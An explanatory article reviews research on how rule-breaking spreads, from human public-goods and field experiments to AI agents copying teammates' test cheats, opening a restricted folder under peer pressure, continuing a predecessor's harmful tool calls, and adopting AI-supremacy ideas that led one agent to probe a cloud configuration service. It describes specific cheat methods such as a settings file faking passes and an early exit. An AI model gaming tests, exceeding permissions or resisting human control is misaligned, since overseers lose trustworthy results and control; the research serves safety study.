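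Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment. When players moved from rounds without punishment to rounds with it, they gave more in the first round, before anyone could assign a point. When punishment ended, contributions dropped at once, and in the newly drawn groups they kept falling to about 2 tokens. Ten rounds of contributing had not made players willing to continue without the threat, so a safeguard that works this way has to stay in place.

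Fines also changed the behaviour of the people who received them. In the groups that stayed together, players who had given less than their full 20 tokens received punishment points on 125 occasions. They gave more in the next round in 89 percent of these cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Players generally received more points the further their contributions fell below the others' average, but some generous players received points too. Fehr and Gächter suggest several reasons, including mistakes, and revenge by fined players who blamed the cooperators.

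Punishment costs both the punisher and the target money, so it can leave a group worse off even while it raises contributions. With punishment, total earnings were higher from the fourth round onward in the groups that stayed together, but only in the last two rounds in the newly drawn groups. In another experiment by Fehr and Gächter, published in 2002, no two players met twice, and each unit spent on punishment cost the target three. Players went through six rounds with punishment and six without, and contributions again rose with punishment and fell without it. But Sigmund notes in *Punish or perish?*, a 2007 review of this research, that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment.

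Sigmund also explains why punishment is hard to sustain if people copy whichever behaviour earns more. Free riders do badly in a population of punishers, so they cannot spread. But people who contribute without punishing earn as much as the punishers, and more whenever there is someone to punish, because they don't pay for fines. They can gradually replace the punishers until too few remain to deter free riding. A few punishers cannot easily turn around a population of free riders either, since they would pay for fines constantly while barely reducing each free rider's earnings. Punishment by peers may therefore keep harmful behaviour rare but fail to reverse it once it is common.

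### Whether cooperation spreads from person to person

A generous player might also affect people outside the group. Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, looked for this in the data from the 2002 experiment. Players changed groups every round and no two players met twice, so one player could influence another without ever meeting them. If Ben gives more after playing with Anna, and Carla gives more after playing with Ben, then Anna has influenced Carla. The experimenters assigned groups at random, so generous people could not seek one another out.

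For each extra unit that one player gave, a member of the same group gave 0.19 units more in the next round. A player one step further away gave 0.07 more in the round after that. When players could punish, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05, and there was also an effect of 0.06 at a third step. Added up over all rounds, the statistically significant effects of one extra unit in the first round came to about three more units from other players. By the same estimates, withholding a unit would reduce what others gave by about three.

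The effects at a distance are the least certain of these findings. If influence passes along a chain, its strength over two steps should be 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04, which is below the estimate of 0.07 but within its margin of error. Three steps at 0.18 each should give about 0.006, a tenth of the estimate of 0.06. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several paths can connect the same two players and influence can last for more than one round, but step-by-step copying still does not obviously explain the three-step estimate.

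*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* reports the opposite result. In its experiments, players kept the same neighbours on a fixed network, and cooperation did not spread from one neighbour to the next. The researchers question how Fowler and Christakis measured distance. They argue that when the same people keep reappearing in different groups, a step between two players partly reflects the link between a person's present behaviour and that person's own past behaviour. The two sets of results are also hard to compare because one comes from fixed neighbours and the other from changing groups. The evidence is stronger for the direct effect, in which people give less after playing with someone who gave little, than for any chain of three.

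Punishment may affect how far cooperation spreads. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) analysed experiments with several kinds of punishment. Cooperation spread from person to person in all of them, but it lasted for more rounds and reached further when punishment cost the punisher little and the punished player a lot. Fowler and Christakis found that each punishment point a player received raised the contribution of someone in that player's next group by 0.13 units. Punishing did not spread in the same way, as players who had just been punished were no more likely to punish others.

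It is much harder to show that behaviour spreads outside the laboratory. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011), Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argue that contagion is generally impossible to separate from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, when researchers can only observe who knows whom and who does what. Suppose two friends start cheating on their taxes, one a year after the other. The second may have copied the first, or both may have a taste for risk that drew them together and would have led each to cheat anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have measured the traits that shape both friendships and behaviour.

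Fowler and Christakis accept that homophily is a problem for observational studies, but it does not undermine their 2010 result because they used random assignment. The problem does apply fully to agents that choose which message boards to read, which is Anderson's point about the July 2026 attack.

### Why more neighbours can make cooperation harder

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), worked out when cooperation can take over a fixed network if players copy success. Each cooperator pays a cost c for every neighbour, and each of those neighbours receives a benefit b. Defectors pay nothing but still benefit from any cooperators next to them. At each step, one player picked at random drops its strategy and takes over that of a neighbour, with a better chance of copying a neighbour who is doing well. If k is the number of neighbours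 each player has, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

"Favours" here means that a single cooperator, placed at random among N players, has more than a 1 in N chance of eventually converting everyone. If payoffs made no difference, its chance would be exactly 1 in N. In a network of 1,000 players, even a chance of 2 in 1,000 would count.

The rule comes from comparing two neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, when a player is about to copy one of them. If every player has six neighbours, the cooperator loses 6c by helping all of its neighbours, while the defector loses nothing. But cooperators tend to sit near other cooperators, because players copy their neighbours. Not counting the player who is choosing, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, and that neighbour's help is worth b. The cooperator therefore does better on average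 if b exceeds 6c. When c is 1, the cooperator is 2 ahead if b is 8 and 1 behind if b is 5.

More links make cooperation harder to sustain because a cooperator has to help every additional neighbour, while it still has only one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. With ten neighbours instead of six, a benefit of 8 would no longer be enough. In a group where everyone is linked to everyone else, cooperators cannot cluster. Defectors gain as much from them as other cooperators do, without helping anyone, so they always do better.

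The rule holds under restrictive assumptions. Payoffs must only slightly influence who copies whom, links must never change, and the population must be much larger than the number of neighbours each player has. Players cannot punish, remember past behaviour or react to what others do. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) describes the original derivation as clever but not rigorous, though mathematicians later proved the rule for certain infinite networks.

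For small populations the rule is too generous. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) gives an exact condition, which becomes

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

when all N players have k neighbours. With six neighbours each, the benefit must be about 6.1 times the cost in a population of 1,000, 6.7 times in one of 100, and 13.5 times in one of 20. In a population of 12, the denominator is zero, and no benefit is large enough. Teams of AI agents are often this small, so b/c > k would badly overstate their prospects even if everything else about the model fitted them.

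The result also depends on how players copy. If a player can keep its current strategy as well as take a neighbour's, the benefit must exceed (k + 2) times the cost, where k is the number of neighbours, so with six neighbours it must exceed eight times the cost. *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) generalises this by letting players give varying weight to their own payoff when they compare themselves with neighbours. Any such weight makes cooperation harder, and above a certain weight no benefit is large enough. Cooperation also cannot win if successful players reproduce first and their offspring then replace a random neighbour, because neighbouring cooperators and defectors then compete directly, and the defector benefits from the cooperator next to it.

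The rule also assumes that cooperators bear a separate cost, c, for each neighbour they help. But posting a warning in a shared team chat takes about the same effort whether two agents read it or twenty. If a helpful act has a fixed total cost C, then c is C/k and the condition for a large population becomes b > C, so adding links would not harm cooperation. Whether to cut links between agents therefore depends partly on what honest agents use them for.

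### Seeing others break a rule

In public goods experiments, giving nothing is selfish but breaks no rule. Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg studied actual rule-breaking in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), using field experiments in Groningen, the Netherlands. In one, they attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the alley wall was clean, 33 percent of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle, compared with 69 percent when the wall was covered in graffiti. In another, they left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a five-euro note visible inside. Thirteen percent of passers-by stole it when the mailbox was clean, and 27 percent did when it had graffiti on it.

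Graffiti does not show anyone how to steal an envelope, so these people were not copying an act. Keizer and colleagues argue that signs of one broken rule weaken people's concern for rules in general. If agents respond similarly, a file full of cheats on tests could make other kinds of misconduct more likely, and an experiment that counted only copies of the original cheat would miss this. But in this field experiment, any other difference between the hours with graffiti and the hours with a clean wall could have affected the whole group that passed. Treating each passer-by as an independent observation therefore makes the results look more certain than they are.

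Whether cheating spreads may also depend on who cheats. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely paid students for each problem they claimed to have solved. An actor posing as a participant finished impossibly fast and left with the maximum payment, so everyone could see he had cheated and got away with it. Cheating rose when he appeared to attend the students' own university but fell when he appeared to attend a rival one. Cheating also fell when the actor only asked a question that drew attention to the chance to cheat.

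The finding suggests that people take their own group's behaviour as a guide to what is acceptable. If the students had been copying what pays, the actor's apparent university would have made no difference, because all of them could see that cheating paid and went unpunished. In 2023, a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies this. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but its result needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

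### What may not carry over to AI agents

The experiments suggest several hypotheses about agents, but agents differ from students in ways that could change the results. A fine works on people because they want the money. An agent has no earnings to keep, and a deduction from its score can affect it during a task only if it reads about the deduction and responds. Fehr and Gächter also link punishment to anger at free riders, who profit at the others' expense. An agent that cheats on its own test may not harm its teammates, so they may have no comparable motive to act. But honest agents in Vaid's experiment reduced cheating with a message alone, which suggests that information may have some of the effect on agents that fines have on people. Reporting a teammate to a human operator may be the closest that agents come to costly punishment.

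Reputation also works differently among AI agents than among people. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players could fine free riders and also refuse to help known free riders in a separate game. With both options, players used fewer fines and targeted them better, and contributions rose more. This works only if a bad reputation stays with the person who earned it. An agent's name may last for only one session, after which the same model starts again with no record. If agents instead judge one another by model, one session's bad reputation could count against every other session of that model.

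The mix of types may not carry over either. The Zurich students included both conditional cooperators and free riders, and how fast contributions fall depends on the mix. A group of agents running one model with one set of instructions might all be of one type. An experimenter could test this with Fischbacher and colleagues' method, by showing fresh sessions every possible number of cheating teammates, from none to all, and recording what each session does. If the sessions give nearly identical answers, the group has no stable minority of honest agents to slow the spread.

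Memory may be the most useful difference between people and agents. In the worked example, contributions stayed at 8.4 after the free rider left because the other players remembered the last average. Nobody can make people forget a bad round, but an operator can clear an agent's context and delete the shared record. If agents match what they read, removing both the cheating agent and the record of its cheating should return the group to its original level, while removing only the agent should not. Testing this would require two groups that differ only in whether the record is kept.

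## Experiments on copying a rule violation

Fischbacher and colleagues studied how people match one another by controlling what each player was told about the others. Vaid used a similar method in 17 experiments with AI agents, mostly by writing teammates' past work into a file and changing one feature of it at a time. These experiments are the strongest causal evidence that seeing one agent cheat leads others to cheat. Vaid recorded each experiment's design, main measure and predicted results before running it.

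The total of 20,111 agents is larger than the number of separate sessions because an agent that worked through several rounds counts once for each round. Four-fifths of the total ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The work is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and its only author has equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations of companies.

### The task and what counted as cheating

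The problems with a faulty test come from a published set called ImpossibleBench. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, where it could read and write files, run the tests and submit its code. The instructions always told agents not to alter or bypass the tests and not to write code for particular test inputs.

Every correct solution fails the faulty test, so an agent that passed it had almost certainly cheated. Vaid counted an agent as honest, however, if it passed by finding a general formula that fit all the visible tests. A program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models blind to each agent's condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. A flagged submission counted as a cheat only if a language model confirmed it. The models confirmed 78 percent of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the program, more than 99 percent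 in the next six experiments.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The agents therefore copied only the idea of answering the faulty test directly, and a filter that looked only for duplicated code would have missed it.

### What moves the base rate

The 7 percent rate for agents working alone comes from 4 of 60 agents cheating, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 16 percent. The 33 percent rate in first-round teams was mostly due to the sentence promising that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Working in a team made little difference by itself. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

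Seeing honest teammates fail can also make agents more likely to cheat, even when they have not seen anyone cheat. When the record held six correct, honest submissions that had all failed the faulty test, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that base rates of rule-breaking were just as sensitive to wording in an office task. Their agent recommended suppliers for a company whose instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases. The two suppliers with the required certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while three without it charged around $3,000 and delivered sooner. Across various wordings and penalties, the least compliant of twelve models chose a certified supplier 43.5 percent of the time and the most compliant 89.5 percent.

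Mentioning a weak penalty could reduce compliance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied when instructed that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. Adding that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely cut compliance to 34 percent, and a large and likely fine restored it to 100 percent. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that the small fine led the model to treat the rule as a price rather than a prohibition, and the price was lower than the extra cost of a certified supplier. They ran each combination only 25 times, so a single percentage can be off by nearly 20 points in either direction, but the drop was 66 points.

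A plea about a deadline had the most uniform effect. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, the plea cut compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. If a company gave all its agents the same urgent deadline, most of them might break a rule at the same time without seeing any other agent break it. Someone who only counted violations could easily mistake this for contagion.

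### From one example to three

In Vaid's live teams, where exposure was not random, 4 percent of agents cheated when their record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent after an accepted cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid planted records with up to three accepted cheats. The last column of the table shows how many agents would cheat after three accepted cheats if each had the same independent effect as the first.

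| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 99.7% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

For gpt-5.6-terra, one example roughly halved the share of honest agents, from 83 percent to 42 percent. If two more examples had each halved it again, about 11 percent would have been honest, but 32 percent were. With 78 agents in each condition, sampling error alone would put the true share after three examples between about 23 and 43 percent. The 11 percent prediction is also uncertain because it is based on measured rates, but it is well below that range.

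The shortfall suggests that runs of the same model differ in how easily an example sways them. Suppose 30 percent of gpt-5.6-terra's runs would never cheat on these tasks, however many teammates did. The 58 percent that cheated after one example would then be 83 percent of the runs that could be swayed. If the second and third examples each swayed 83 percent of the remaining runs that could be swayed, 69 percent of all runs would cheat after three examples, almost exactly what Vaid observed.

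However, the immune share was chosen to fit one result, so it is weak evidence that some runs are immune. All runs may be equally easy to sway, with a second cheat of the same kind adding little to the first. Vaid gave each problem to several agents, so the results for individual problems could help to separate these explanations. If the holdouts cluster on a few problems, those problems probably make agents harder to sway. The difference matters for a large group because immune runs would stay honest however many cheats there were. But a 30 percent immune share would stop the spread only if R0 without them was below about 1.4.

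None of the three models needed several examples before it responded, at least when the cheats were labelled as accepted. For gpt-5.6-terra, which had the most room to rise further, the first example added 41 points and the next two together added 10.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The other OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more after seeing one. Pooling ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. A different method gives 63, but it excludes models that never cheated in either condition, including Claude Opus 5.5. Because the models differed so much, the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one of them.

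### Permission or method

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted shows an agent a method that works and suggests that using it is allowed. Vaid's experiments with gpt-5.6-luna included cases with either cue alone, both or neither.

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Passing the tests means acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

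Either a visible cheat or a mention of acceptance was enough on its own to make many agents cheat. A visible cheat raised the cheating rate by 58 percentage points when acceptance wasn't mentioned and by 52 points when it was. Mentioning acceptance raised the rate by 38 points without a visible cheat and by 32 points with one. The rates for the four conditions come from three experiments that used somewhat different problems, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

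Removing individual cues from the accepted record had less effect. Without the sentence about acceptance, 68 of 84 agents cheated, and without the labels on the submissions, 74 of 84 did, compared with 81 with both. Each cue may partly make up for the other's absence. Most agents even copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which is hard to explain if they were only looking for permission. The cheating code still passed the faulty test when the agents ran it themselves.

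Copying also depended on how the cheat was written. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. This might explain why showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised the number who cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Telling them that it was a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. Tests that use a cheat written by experimenters could therefore greatly underestimate how readily agents copy one another.

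Who had used the method mattered less. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents cheated when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own. An agent's own past cheating therefore influences it almost as strongly as someone else's, which helps to explain why agents keep cheating once they have started.

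When agents explained in writing why they had copied a cheat, they often cited its acceptance. Vaid treats these explanations cautiously, since a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it. Vaid therefore also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to examine Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe measured how closely the model's activity resembled the activity produced when the instructions permitted cheating. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. An unlabelled example may therefore register as partial permission, in which case the 58-point effect in the table doesn't come purely from showing agents how to cheat.

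A third possibility is that some agents took the acceptance as evidence that the faulty test was right. When Vaid added a note to the accepted record admitting that the test was faulty, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that passed the test fell from 86 to 44 percent. For gpt-5.6-terra it fell from 61 to 32 percent, and for gpt-5.6-luna only from 95 to 81 percent. The method and the acceptance both stayed in the record. The note may have corrected a mistaken belief about the test, or reminded agents that they could report the test.

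### Rules that anyone knows how to break

When breaking a rule takes no skill, any effect of seeing others break it must come from something other than learning how. Check Point, which sells security software for AI agents, tested such a case. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa), written by one of its engineers, describes an agent on a finance team that needed a file for a report but had instructions not to open the folder containing it. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the experimenters.

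The agent opened the restricted folder less often when teammates argued for opening it. It did so in 33 percent of runs without such arguments, 11 percent when teammates insisted that someone had lifted the restriction, 9 percent when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and 17 percent when one asked the agent to return a favour. In another series, teammates first agreed to respect the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them. The agent opened the folder in 44 percent of runs when no teammate changed course, 74 percent when four did and 98 percent when eight did.

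This pattern differs from that of gpt-5.6-terra. If each reversal had acted independently, the rise from 44 to 74 percent after four would imply 88 percent after eight. The actual figure was higher, so the later reversals had more effect than the earlier ones. The agent may have responded to most of the team changing its mind. In Vaid's experiment that varied the number of cheats, agents saw at most three, and each cheat also supplied a working solution.

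The Check Point result needs independent replication. The account doesn't identify the model or give the exact number of runs per condition, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that agents influence one another this way. The engineers also tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which made the agent unusually easy to sway. The comparison within each series is still informative because the runs differed only in what the teammates posted.

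In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason, and about nine times in ten it gave no explanation. The agents in Okamoto and colleagues' experiments were more open, mentioning the rule in their reasoning in 96 percent of violations, usually to explain why they were overriding it. But an agent that admits to breaking a rule may still not reveal who influenced it, so reading agents' explanations is a poor way to look for contagion.

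News about what happened to another rule-breaker can also change behaviour. Okamoto and colleagues told some of their purchasing agents that another company had been fined. When the fine for the agents' own company was small and unlikely, this news raised compliance from 8 to 92 percent in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect, clearly lowering compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok. The agents did not see how the other company broke the rule, and choosing a cheaper supplier takes no special method, so some models respond strongly to what an example shows about the consequences.

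### Carrying the cheat to a new problem

Vaid also tested whether agents would keep cheating once the example was gone from the record. Agents solved one problem with a record that showed an accepted cheat, then solved a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record. Seventy percent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose record had been empty for both problems.

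The difference shrank to 7 percentage points when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. Of these fresh agents, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32 percent cheated if it had not. With 168 agents in each condition, this gap could be due to chance, though the true effect might be as large as about 17 points.

In the single conversation, the agent could still read the example and its own first solution, which was usually also a cheat. The notes apparently carried over little of this, so starting a new session may remove most of the influence if only a summary passes between sessions. Cheating can spread, however, through a shared memory that keeps the code itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) had a cheating agent and an honest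 one solve the same series of tasks and store their code and results where the honest one could read them. Several models then took up the cheat on later tasks, most often Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-235B.

### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one planted agent cheated in each round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

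The planted agent cannot have started all of this cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 other agents in its network. Even if all six copied it at once, they would account for less than a third of the 11 percent. The most likely source of the remaining cheating is the honest neighbours' failing code, which raised cheating to 14 percent in the separate experiment. The faulty test therefore probably led many agents to cheat independently of the planted agent, and copying then added to their number.

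Forty-four percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This is consistent with copying, but Vaid did not randomly assign which agents would have cheating neighbours, except where the planted cheater was involved. The networks worked on two problems, and no agent cheated on the second. If the comparison combines both problems, part of the gap comes from one problem being more tempting to cheat on than the other.

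On the second problem, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 observations, which count about 764 agents once in each of four rounds. At most 24 of these agents, six in each of four networks, were next to a planted cheater. Still, if those agents had copied at a rate of 44 percent, about ten would have cheated. The same model with the same rule therefore copied readily on one problem and not at all on another, which is a reason to test agents on many problems before settling on an adoption rate.

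Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26 percent in clustered ones. A simple contagion should spread further through random links, as cheating did here, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

### Taking over a harmful run

In RogueHandoff-20, the main test by Wu and colleagues, an agent takes over another agent's work halfway through. The 20 scenarios cover matters such as refunds, medical privacy and shutting down a model. In each one, the agent has four tools: two for inspecting the situation, one that commits the violation and one that resolves the matter safely. The first agent inspects the situation and calls the harmful tool, but the run stops before the call takes effect. The new agent then takes over, and a log outside its control records whether it commits the violation.

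For comparison, Wu and colleagues also gave the same models the harmful request directly, with no predecessor. The inherited history contains that request, so an agent that continues the harmful behaviour may be obeying the request more than copying its predecessor. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model did harm.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited run |
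|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Inheriting the run made almost no difference for Qwen3.8-27B, which had also written the predecessor's part, because it would do nearly anything harmful when asked directly. For the other models, inheritance added 30 to 45 points. GLM-5.3 did harm in seven scenarios after inheriting the run but not after a direct request, and the reverse never happened. A developer who tested only whether GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests would have greatly overestimated its safety as a successor.

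The effect depended heavily on whether the history included a finished tool call. When Wu and colleagues cut the history short, DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm, even when three-quarters of the history remained. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 60 shortened runs. All six were among the 22 runs where the retained part ended in a complete tool call; the other 38 broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. The researchers did not vary the kind of ending independently of its content, but the pattern suggests that models are more likely to copy a completed action than a partly explained plan.

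A short calculation shows why 20 harmless runs still leave room for a rate of nearly 14 percent. If a model does harm with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent tasks is (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual standard:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The researchers would need 299 harmless runs in a row to bring the limit below 1 percent. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest runs in Vaid's experiment are consistent with a dishonesty rate of up to 3.5 percent. These limits apply only to tasks like the ones tested, and a deployed agent may face more tempting tasks.

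### Why studies rank the models differently

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the one Claude model did not. Hu and colleagues, from Meta and Duke University, found nearly the reverse. They trained small open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing automated tests, until the models learned to cheat. They then gave the code those models wrote to other models as examples from a teammate.

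One trained model mostly cheated by adding a settings file that made failing tests appear to pass. The other mostly cheated by ending the test program early with a success signal. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of these tricks, passed the normal tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks could not bypass. The table shows how often models cheated after seeing ten submissions from the teammate, or after receiving a plan from the model that used the settings file.

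| Model | Code with settings file | Code with early exit | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 16.0% |

Even within this table, the models rank differently on copying code and on following a plan to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the settings file more than any other model but seldom followed a plan to cheat, while Llama 3.3 70B ignored the code but followed the plan more often than any other. With an honest planner, none of these models cheated on any attempt. Hu and colleagues think the settings file spread more easily than the exit command because it looks like ordinary, reusable test setup, whereas the command has no obvious connection to the problem.

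A low rate of copying can also have causes other than honesty. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to recognise or reproduce the trick. A model that programs well may instead solve the problem, in which case it passes the stricter check and cannot count as having copied. Neither cause explains the honesty of Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiment, where no correct solution could pass and the model correctly identified the faulty test every time.

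GPT-5.5 looked less resistant once it had failed. When Hu and colleagues let models whose first attempt failed see the error messages and try again, GPT-5.5 adopted the settings-file cheat 15 percent of the time after three examples and 25 percent after ten. A version of GPT-5.5 that Wu and colleagues accessed through another company did harm in 10 of 19 runs inherited from another agent. Its near-zero rate of copying on the first attempt is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under pressure or when taking over from another agent.

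The cheat could also spread more easily as it passed from agent to agent. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each new agent saw only code from the one before it, so the trained cheater directly influenced only the first agent in the chain. Overall, honest solutions tended to displace the cheats. But on hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, the early-exit cheat became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. Comments justifying the cheat also appeared in the code and became more frequent and more persuasive.

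The researchers then showed other models the code from the sixth agent in such a chain. After a failed first attempt and ten examples, GPT-5.5 adopted the cheat 29 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when the examples came from the original cheater. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 0 to 38 percent. The comments may not fully explain the increase, because Gemini 3.1 Pro programs much better than the small model that started the chain, and its code may have been more convincing even without them. Either way, an adoption rate measured with the first version of a cheat can underestimate adoption of later versions.

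Agents that assign work can expose other agents to more cheating without cheating themselves. Hu and colleagues asked coordinating agents to choose among four programming agents for each task, based on the programmers' earlier submissions and records of passing tests. Several coordinators chose the cheating programmer more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. In a team that shares its code, the other agents would then see more cheating.

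In most of these experiments, the researchers planted or trained the first cheater. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang did neither in a study described by the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita in *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*. Pairs of agents checked each other's work and could approve it only after reading a complete log, but the logs were too long to send. Agents broke the rule in 94 percent of the task sequences. With gpt-5.6-luna, Vaid's main model, the violation typically spread by contagion, as one agent broke the rule and received a reward, and its partner then did the same. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually broke the rule independently, without discussing it, which suggests a common cause rather than contagion.

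## Experiments on ideas and attitudes passed on in conversation

An agent that reads a teammate's cheating code can reuse the trick. A conversation can also change what an agent pursues, even without giving it any finished work to copy. One agent may persuade another, bias it through cues that neither would recognise, or provoke it into retaliating.

### One persuasive agent in a team of six

Papadopoulos and colleagues call self-spreading ideas mind viruses. In their first experiment, six agents shared a workspace, took programming tasks from a queue and could send one another private messages. Each ran for 30 turns. One agent had different instructions from the rest, which gave it an idea and a desire to spread it. Its only tool was private messaging, so it had to persuade the others through conversation.

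Two of the ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, were benign. The harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany, depending on the version). Another language model rewrote the planted agent's instructions over about nine generations, and the versions that spread best survived. The results therefore show what an optimised message can do, but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary conversation would have the same effect.

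Shortly before the end of a run, the software warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to write in its private memory file. A language model then graded the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which required the agent itself to advocate the idea, counted as infection. An agent that discussed the idea throughout the run but left no trace of it in the file would count as unaffected. DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to its file in the AI welfare runs, apparently because it handled the tool badly rather than because it resisted the idea.

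A score of 3 was also harder to reach for whale welfare than for AI supremacy. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1, and it had to develop its own arguments or start a project to score 3. For AI supremacy, an agent could score 3 by writing instructions for other agents to resist human control, even if it took the wording from the planted agent.

Benign ideas still spread more widely. AI welfare took hold in every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2. AI supremacy took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be harder to infect with harmful ideas, but note that the models also differ in other ways.

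One such complication is that the researchers optimised the harmful messages on Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models faced messages tuned for a different model. They also tried to optimise harmful messages on Claude Haiku 4.5 and failed every time, so the evidence for its resistance is stronger than the evidence for GPT-5.4's. All four researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme, so an outside replication of the Claude results would be useful.

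The style of the messages seems to have helped the harmful ideas spread. Many of the optimised messages dwelt on consciousness, survival after a memory wipe or membership of a science-fiction network, regardless of the idea they carried. Most of the language models that the researchers asked to write such messages used these themes from the start, so the selection process did not create them. When the researchers had the themes removed, the messages generally spread less well, with the largest drop for the harmful ones.

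### What the converted agents did

Converted agents often abandoned their work. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started writing software to interpret whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, which they could not do because they had no email. In runs where the ideology was AI supremacy, Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote manifestos, edited a start-up file so that their slogans would reappear, and wrote programs to insert the ideology into other files. They also often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined, including in conversations without the planted agent.

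In 1 of 20 trials, an agent took more dangerous steps, examining the machine's network and trying to send a command to the cloud provider's internal configuration service. This caused no real harm. With so few trials, the true rate of such escalation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent, so it may be rare or happen regularly.

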